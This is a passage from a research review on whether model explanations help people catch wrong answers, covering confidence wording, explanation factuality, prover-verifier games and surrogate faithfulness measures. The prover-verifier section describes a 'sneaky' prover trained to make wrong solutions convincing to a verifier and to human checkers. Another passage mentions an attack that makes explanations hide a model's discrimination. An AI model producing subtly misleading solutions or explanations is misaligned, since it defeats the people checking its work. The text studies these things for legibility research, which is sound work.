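Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-confidence answer. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still didn't choose better answers themselves because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. The gain comes from putting the model's confidence into words, so a user who could already see the confidence score might learn nothing more from the wording.

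Zhu and colleagues found no such benefit with model raters. They reworded each model's least confident justifications to sound uncertain, trying every cut-off from none to all. Rewording either none or all of the justifications usually worked best, and the improvement in balanced verifiability was typically below 0.02. The results may differ partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which makes confidence a more useful guide than in an ordinary sample.

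### Adding evidence to a justification

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in simpler language. On GSM8K, all three lowered balanced verifiability for every model tested. Two other methods worked, and both add information that the original justification lacks.

Reflect-and-rephrase, which is used for mathematics, starts with several other answers the model has given to the same question. A language model notes where these disagree with the main answer, then rewrites the justification to point out doubtful steps without changing the final answer.

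Oracle-rephrase, for factual questions, splits the justification into separate claims. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether each claim is correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the rewritten justification includes a visible note beside each claim that failed the check. The table shows how much each method raised balanced verifiability:

| Model | Reflect-and-rephrase, MATH500 | Reflect-and-rephrase, GSM8K | Oracle-rephrase, MMLU | Oracle-rephrase, TruthfulQA |
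|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.040 | +0.027 | +0.086 | +0.069 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | +0.024 | +0.048 | +0.066 | +0.038 |
| OLMo2-7B | +0.061 | +0.083 | +0.045 | +0.026 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and some may come from making raters more sceptical in general. For Llama on MATH500, reflect-and-rephrase raised both scores on wrong answers by 11 points, but lowered the scores on right answers by 5 and 2 points. It did not consistently help on factual questions, and lowered Tulu's score on TruthfulQA by 0.069.

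Zhu and colleagues did not test whether readers need the rewritten justification at all. A short note that the model gave a different answer in three of five attempts might work as well as reflect-and-rephrase, and a model strong enough to check every claim could probably judge the final answer directly. The added value of the text is how much it helps readers beyond these simpler warnings. The test also had no human participants.

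### Explanations that contradict the input

The idea of treating false statements in an explanation as a sign that the answer may be wrong predates today's reasoning models. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave GPT-3 and similar models a few worked examples with explanations, then asked them to answer new questions and explain their answers. They checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning it agreed with the passage the model had to read, and consistent, meaning it supported the model's answer.

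In one case, a passage stated that a manga series had 24 volumes, but the model wrote in its explanation that the series had 64 and gave 64 as its answer. The explanation was consistent with the answer but not factual, which is common. On an artificial reading task, when InstructGPT wrote its explanations after its answers, they supported the answers 95.2% of the time but agreed with the passage only 51.6% of the time.

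An explanation's factuality was a much better guide than its consistency to whether the answer was right. On the same task, factuality matched correctness in 89.6% of cases, meaning that the explanation was factual and the answer right, or the explanation was false and the answer wrong. Consistency matched correctness in only 57.2%. A reader who checks only whether the explanation supports the answer would therefore miss most of the signs that the answer is wrong.

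Ye and Durrett then had a program choose the first of InstructGPT's five most likely answers that had a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The artificial task suits this method unusually well because each explanation consists of two sentences that the program can look up in the passage. Once the program has confirmed that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, it has nearly confirmed that Mary hangs out with a student.

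On more natural tasks, the researchers estimated an explanation's factuality by counting how many of its words also appeared in the input. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, a small model that adjusted InstructGPT's answers using only the probabilities InstructGPT assigned reached 65.4% accuracy with 128 labelled examples. Adding word overlap raised accuracy to 68.5%. The gain is only about 3 points, but the comparison measures how much the explanation adds beyond the probabilities, which few studies of written justifications do.

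These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to verify. They also help explain why sources were useful in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Readers who have a passage or a reliable source can check an explanation against something the model didn't write.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions in which errors are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

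1. The verifier learns from solutions with known answers to score how likely a solution is to be correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it earns one for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The next round trains a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions, so it learns to catch the latest tricks.

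Kirchner and colleagues define two ideal properties. Completeness means the helpful prover is always right and always convinces the verifier, and soundness means no sneaky prover can get a wrong solution accepted. Neither requires the solution to show how the model found its answer, so the aim is close to the error-detection criterion and separate from faithfulness.

The researchers also tested the solutions on people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When a prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round. By the end, they were as accurate as they had been on solutions from the model before training, which was much worse at mathematics. The method therefore mainly kept solutions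 from becoming harder to check as the model improved.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes had become subtler. This suggests that solutions that fool a small verifier can fool people too, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot study behind this result had design flaws. The results of training also depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

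Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that accuracy in the original study was about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. They try to avoid this loss by using two models. The solver is trained only to get right answers, and the translator rewrites the solver's solutions in a checkable form while keeping the same answers.

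In Kim and Lee's test with small models, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. The translator preserves accuracy, but they did not test whether people find its solutions easier to check. It also isn't clear that the translator learns to expose the solver's mistakes, because when the solver is wrong, the reward formula penalises an unconvincing translation even more than a convincing one.

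Separate translators may become more relevant if models do less of their reasoning in text. A justification that someone can check would still be useful, even if the model wrote it only after reaching the answer.

Other researchers have moved the checking from training to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed program questions the model about each answer before accepting it. The paper notes that most research on verifying model outputs either uses verification only for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Assuming an error-free checker is reasonable for a program checking a formal proof, but not for readers like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who accepted most of the self-contradictory explanations.

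## How error detection compares with surrogate measures

Researchers need known answers, examples of the model's mistakes and often human participants to test whether an explanation helps someone catch errors. Surrogate measures avoid most of these requirements by comparing the explanation only with the model. Perturbation tests alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. Other tests build a predictor from the explanation and check how well it imitates the model, or train a program to stand in for the explanation's human reader.

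### Perturbation tests

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the deletion test, a version of the comprehensiveness test for images. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time, and a bigger fall in the classifier's score counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful. Because the altered pictures are unlike the training data, a variant called ROAR (remove and retrain) retrains the classifier after each removal, but it then no longer tests the original classifier. Explanation methods also get better scores if they fill in missing pixels the same way the test does.

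For data in tables, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, examine a common measure called PGI (prediction gap on important features). It adds random noise δ to the highest-ranked features and averages the change in the model's output:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big|$$

A companion measure, PGU, adds noise to the lowest-ranked features, so a small change is better.

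Suppose a model outputs 1 when feature *X*<sub>1</sub> is positive and 0 otherwise, and ignores feature *X*<sub>2</sub>. For an input where both features equal 2, the correct explanation ranks *X*<sub>1</sub> first. But a little noise never pushes *X*<sub>1</sub> below zero, so PGI is 0 whichever feature the explanation ranks first. Wider noise distinguishes the two explanations, but it also creates inputs unlike any in the data. Rawal and colleagues point out that choosing the width well would require knowing the correct explanation in advance.

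They also argue that these measures are circular. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of an input, so a measure that scores explanations on similar copies will favour LIME almost by definition. To test this, they used an existing attack that hides discrimination. The attacked model bases its decisions about real people on a protected characteristic, such as gender, but causes LIME or SHAP to highlight a harmless feature instead. PGI failed to rank the accurate explanation above the misleading ones in three of ten such cases, and PGU failed in seven.

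### Predictors built from explanations

If an explanation describes a model accurately, a program should be able to use it to reproduce the model's outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) turns each explanation into one curve per feature. A partial dependence plot is already such a curve, showing the model's average output when one feature takes a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. SHAP and LIME only score individual predictions, so Selbæk and Hammer sort those predictions into 20 groups by the feature's value and average the scores in each group.

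The predictor reads each curve at the new input's value and adds up the readings:

$$g(x) = c_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

If a diabetes model's average output is 0.35, and the curves give +0.20 for a patient's glucose and −0.05 for their body mass index, the predictor outputs 0.50. Apart from the constant *c*<sub>0</sub>, the procedure fits nothing, so a powerful learner can't make up for a poor explanation. The score on new inputs is

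$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

where *f̄* is the model's average output. Perfect imitation scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method's score fell below zero, so the score depends on what the explanation contains. LIME scored low partly because its curves are too flat. Letting the predictor stretch each curve by a fitted amount raised LIME to 0.76 but SHAP only to 0.82.

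A sum of separate curves can't represent interactions, such as a drug that is dangerous only in combination with another. If the features are statistically independent, the summed partial dependence curves are provably the best approximation of this kind, so any remaining error comes from interactions in the model rather than a flaw in the explanation. Features in real data are rarely independent, and SHAP did better than partial dependence on such data.

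Selbæk and Hammer also compared their predictors with the true outcomes. The SHAP predictor separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.895, while the models themselves reached 0.917. Although this test needs the true outcomes, it measures how much of the models' skill the explanations preserve and doesn't identify which of the models' predictions are wrong.

Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the inputs in the dataset closest on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original input. Suppose the data for the two-feature model form four clusters, one in each quarter of the plot. For an input in the upper right, the nearest neighbours on *X*<sub>1</sub> all come from the right half, where the model outputs 1, so AXE gives the correct explanation a score near 1. The nearest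 neighbours on *X*<sub>2</sub> come from the whole upper half, where the outputs are mixed, so an explanation that ranks *X*<sub>2</sub> highest scores about 0.5.

AXE ranked the honest explanation first in all ten attack cases, and it uses only real inputs. But it does not measure whether a feature raised or lowered the output. It would also give full marks to a feature the model never uses if that feature separated the model's outputs as well as the features it does use. For example, where postcode closely tracks ethnicity, AXE could score an explanation that names postcode almost as highly as one that correctly names ethnicity.

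The same idea works for written explanations. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) studied a model that scores images of colorectal tumour tissue for risk. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, describe 132 small patches of tissue. GPT-4o then used each description and a proposed explanation to guess whether the risk model's score was high or low. The AUROC values below measure how well these guesses separated high scores from low ones, so they don't measure error detection.

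| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells raise the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| A more detailed version from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| The simple explanation reversed | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels | 0.55 | 0.60 |

When the explanation was reversed, GPT-4o's guesses reversed too, which is good evidence that it was following the explanation and not its own medical knowledge. The test was too coarse to distinguish the detailed explanation from the simple one. The test's main advantage is that it does not require patient outcomes, which may take years to become known.

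### Simulated users

A simulated user learns a task from the same material that a person in an experiment would see. Chen, Johnson and colleagues call their version SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They choose a question for users to answer and build a dataset in which each example contains an input, its explanation and the right answer. They train a machine-learning model on some of the examples and test it on the rest. They repeat this for each type of explanation and compare the accuracies.

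They tried three questions: what the model would output, whether its output would rise if a particular feature increased, and whether someone had damaged the training data by replacing some people's ages with the average age. The table compares the trained program with human participants. The human results for predicting the output come from an earlier experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, and the other human results come from groups of 20 online workers.

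| Question | Who answered | No explanation | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Program | 88.7% | 100% | – |
| Model's output | People | 70.7% | 81.9% | – |
| Effect of raising a feature | Program | 60.3% | 99.7% | 64.9% |
| Effect of raising a feature | People | 48.6% | 69.4% | 41.4% |
| Damaged training data | Program | 67.3% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Damaged training data | People | 40.7% | 48.0% | 67.4% |

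When one explanation helped the program far more than another, it also helped people more. But the program's accuracy was far from people's, because many people never learned to use explanations that the program used almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

The best explanation method also depends on the question. LIME's weights are slopes, so they show what happens when a feature increases. A positive SHAP score doesn't mean raising the feature would raise the output, and SHAP barely helped with predicting the effect of an increase. But SHAP was much better than LIME for finding damaged data. Neither result shows which method is better for finding wrong predictions.

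SimEvals could directly test whether explanations help detect wrong predictions if the simulated user were trained to judge whether the model's prediction is right. The simulated user would then be a detector like Ye and Durrett's calibrator, and training it would require correct answers. The other versions of SimEvals are surrogates because they train the simulated user to answer a different question.

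Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, replace the trained program with GPT-4. Their benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and GPT-4 has to predict how likely a smaller language model is to answer "yes". For each new question, it sees the ten most similar earlier questions with the smaller model's answers and explanations of them. It never sees an explanation for the new question, because that could give away the answer. If *y* is the true probability of "yes" and *ỹ* is GPT-4's estimate, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

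$$y\log\frac{y}{\tilde y} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde y}$$

An estimate of 70% when the truth is 90% costs about 0.12, and a perfect estimate costs nothing.

Without explanations, GPT-4's average penalty was 0.10 for one small model and 0.08 for the other. With four kinds of explanation, including written reasoning and lists of influential words, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. No method gave a reliable improvement.

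GPT-4 can use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model that follows a simple formula. The penalty fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when GPT-4 had a vague description of the formula, and to 0.16 when it had the exact weights. With a real model, ten human labellers who worked 40 hours each showed no clear overall benefit from explanations, like GPT-4. Explanations did help people on a few topics where they made no difference to GPT-4, such as hiring decisions.

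ALMANACS deliberately uses questions that have no right answers. If the questions were about calculus, an "explanation" that taught calculus would help GPT-4 predict the answers of a model that usually gets calculus right, without revealing anything about the model. Avoiding such questions is sensible in a test of simulatability, but it means that ALMANACS can't measure error detection.

### Perfect imitation without error detection

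A hypothetical spam filter marks every email that contains a link as spam. In a test on 100 emails, it marks 40 as spam, of which 4 are legitimate, and lets through 60, of which 6 are spam. It is wrong about 10% of the time whichever answer it gives.

The explanation "The filter looks only for links" is completely accurate but doesn't help identify which of the filter's answers are wrong. A predictor built from it matches the filter on all 100 emails, including its 10 mistakes, and a simulated user who reads it can predict every output. It also passes a perturbation test, because deleting the link always changes the filter's answer from "spam" to "not spam". However, a detector that uses only whether an email contains a link has an AUROC of 0.5.

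Now suppose someone wrongly explains that the filter marks emails as spam only if they have a link and come from an unknown sender. Of the 40 emails with links, five come from known senders, including all four legitimate ones. A predictor built from this explanation matches the filter on 95 emails, so it scores worse as an imitation. But if a program flags the five emails on which the predictor and the filter disagree, the filter is wrong on four of them, and the AUROC is about 0.69.

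The false explanation detects errors because it uses something the filter ignores. The circuit that left out most of GPT-2's errors was a good detector for a similar reason. A surrogate can therefore rank two explanations in the opposite order from the error-detection criterion even when the measurements are accurate.

Accurate imitation can still help people predict failures. Schirris and colleagues describe a classifier of cows and camels that actually distinguishes meadows from deserts. Someone who knows this can predict that it will call a cow on sand a camel. If they can see the cow, they can reject that answer without the explanation, but the explanation tells them what sort of photographs the classifier will fail on.

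### Whether the measures rank explanations alike

Surrogate measures sometimes disagree even with one another. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations so that they would know which of two versions was worse. They then recorded how often each measure ranked the intact version higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Measure | What it checks | Against heavy noise | Against shuffled values |
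|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing random groups of features changes the output in line with their scores | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's *R*² | Whether the summed curves imitate the model | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Infidelity | Whether small random changes to the input affect the output as the scores predict | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Whether a few features receive most of the importance | 36.4% | 29.1% |

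Infidelity usually gave a better score to the shuffled explanation, which assigns the right amounts of influence to the wrong feature values. Sparseness favoured damaged explanations throughout, because noise tends to exaggerate a few features. The test may favour Selbæk and Hammer's own measure because it damaged curves, the form that their measure uses, but a measure that ranks a shuffled explanation above the original is still not measuring faithfulness.

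*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) provides the closest comparison with error detection. The researchers showed 320 members of the public photographs with a classifier's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. One group saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. About two thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong, half of these because the researchers had manipulated the image. The table gives participants' average accuracy on everyday objects and animals from ImageNet and on dog breeds.

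| Participants saw the confidence score and | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of an image that best supports the classifier's answer. The heatmap of the most prominent object comes from a separate program that doesn't use the classifier, yet it worked about as well as Grad-CAM. Similar images helped most on ImageNet, but both similar images and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. This may be the problem Ford and Keane tried to avoid by showing clear examples instead of similar ones.

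Heatmaps do better when Nguyen and colleagues use only unmanipulated ImageNet photographs and weight them by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset. Accuracy then rises from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a heatmap. However, the heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier also raised accuracy, so much of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object.

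Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether the Pointing Game and two other measures of a heatmap's overlap with a human-drawn box around the object predicted how well people did with that heatmap. The highest correlation with participants' accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both image sets, correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

This is good evidence that a well-placed heatmap doesn't help people much, but it doesn't cover deletion tests, because overlap with a human drawing measures plausibility. The correlations also include only images the classifier got right, because the boxes mark the true object and wouldn't fit a wrong answer. They therefore show how the scores relate to accepting correct predictions, but not how they relate to catching errors.

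Colin and colleagues did examine faithfulness scores, but they tested whether people could predict the model's output. In their experiments, 1,150 online workers studied images with the model's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. The workers then predicted the model's answers for new images without heatmaps. If ψ<sup>(K)</sup> is a person who has studied *K* examples with explanations and ψ<sup>(0)</sup> is one who has studied the same examples without them, the usefulness of the explanations is

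$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value above 1 means that explanations helped. The true answer doesn't appear in the formula, and Colin and colleagues deliberately didn't show it to participants. These are the results combined over different numbers of examples:

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | ImageNet, half misclassified |
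|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped people discover that the wolf classifier relied on the background. But on the ImageNet pictures, no method did better than giving people no explanation. The standard faithfulness scores did not predict when a method would help.

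The ImageNet experiment comes close to testing error detection, though that was not its purpose. The task had only two possible answers. Anyone who recognised the object and could predict the model's answer would know whether the model was wrong. Every method failed there, which is consistent with HIVE, where heatmaps barely helped people identify mistakes.

Comparisons between methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods also differ in appearance and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied only the correctness of the explanations. They simulated an AI that labels a wavy line "A" or "B" depending on whether one short stretch contains a peak or a valley. The rest of the line has random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people need a heatmap to find the stretch that matters. The researchers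 split 200 participants into four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice lines with feedback, each participant predicted the label of 20 more.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People's accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but it did not fall meaningfully further at 55%. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%. People at 70% correctness were already scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing, which makes the levelling off less surprising. The experiment could not determine whether accuracy is lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, and differences of that size may well occur between real explanation methods.

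Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and many of the others did little better than guessing. People's ratings fell more slowly than their performance as the heatmaps became less correct. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed when the heatmaps were 55% correct.

The simulated AI never made a mistake, so a correct heatmap was right about both the AI and the task. Baer and colleagues propose a further experiment that separately varies whether the AI and the explanation are correct. It could show whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation accurately reveals it.

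LIME and SHAP rank differently on different measures. SHAP imitated models much better than LIME in Selbæk and Hammer's tests, while LIME was far better for answering one of Chen and colleagues' questions. LIME also did slightly better in Ye and Durrett's error detector. These studies used different data and models, so their results don't contradict one another, but they give no reason to expect one ranking to hold for every use. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would score the same explanations by a faithfulness measure and by how much they improve error detection, on both right and wrong predictions.

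### The case for surrogate measures

The first argument for surrogate measures is that they require less human labour. The human check of ALMANACS took 400 hours of labelling for 1,848 predictions. Mills and colleagues note that developers can't tune a method automatically if every adjustment requires a new experiment with people. They also mention a project that generated an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, far more than anyone could check by hand.

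Correct answers can also be hard to get, and errors may be rare, as Hu and colleagues found. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, researchers need about 10,000 labelled predictions to collect 100 errors. A surrogate measure can use every prediction, even when the correct answer is unknown.

The strongest argument, however, is that many people want to know about the model rather than whether individual answers are accurate. An auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination needs to know whether its model uses gender, even if most of the model's predictions are right. An explanation that reveals this may not help anyone detect errors. Mills and colleagues add that an explanation can't be both faithful and complete unless it helps people predict the model's behaviour, so a method that fails their test must be unfaithful or incomplete.

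These arguments justify using surrogates to study a model, but a surrogate score isn't evidence that an explanation helps users catch mistakes. Screening with an imitation test could even discard a useful explanation, as it would in the spam example. Where labelled predictions already exist, a trained detector is a better first step in screening explanations for error detection. It takes little more effort than a surrogate test and measures whether an explanation contains information that helps detect errors, though people may not be able to use that information.

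| | Plausibility ratings | Surrogate measures | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Raters, or annotations made earlier | None, except to check that a simulated user resembles real ones | Needed to test human readers, but not to test a detector |
| Correct answers | Not needed | Usually not needed | Needed |
| Errors | Not needed | Not needed | Often hundreds |
| Access to the model | Explanations only | Recorded outputs for imitation and simulated users, many extra runs for perturbation tests, retraining for ROAR | Predictions, confidence scores and explanations |
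| Cost | Moderate, and rises with every method compared | Usually low after the explanations exist | Low for a detector with existing labels, high for professionals or rare errors |
| What it can wrongly reward | A convincing case for a wrong answer, or an accurate model's explanations over a weak model's | An explanation method that shares the test's assumptions, or a feature that merely accompanies the output | A repeated confidence score if the baseline leaves it out, or a pattern found only in the test data |
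| Suitable uses | Finding explanations that people can't read or don't accept | Developing explanation methods, auditing what a model relies on, studying questions with no right answer | Deciding which predictions to accept and which to send to a person |
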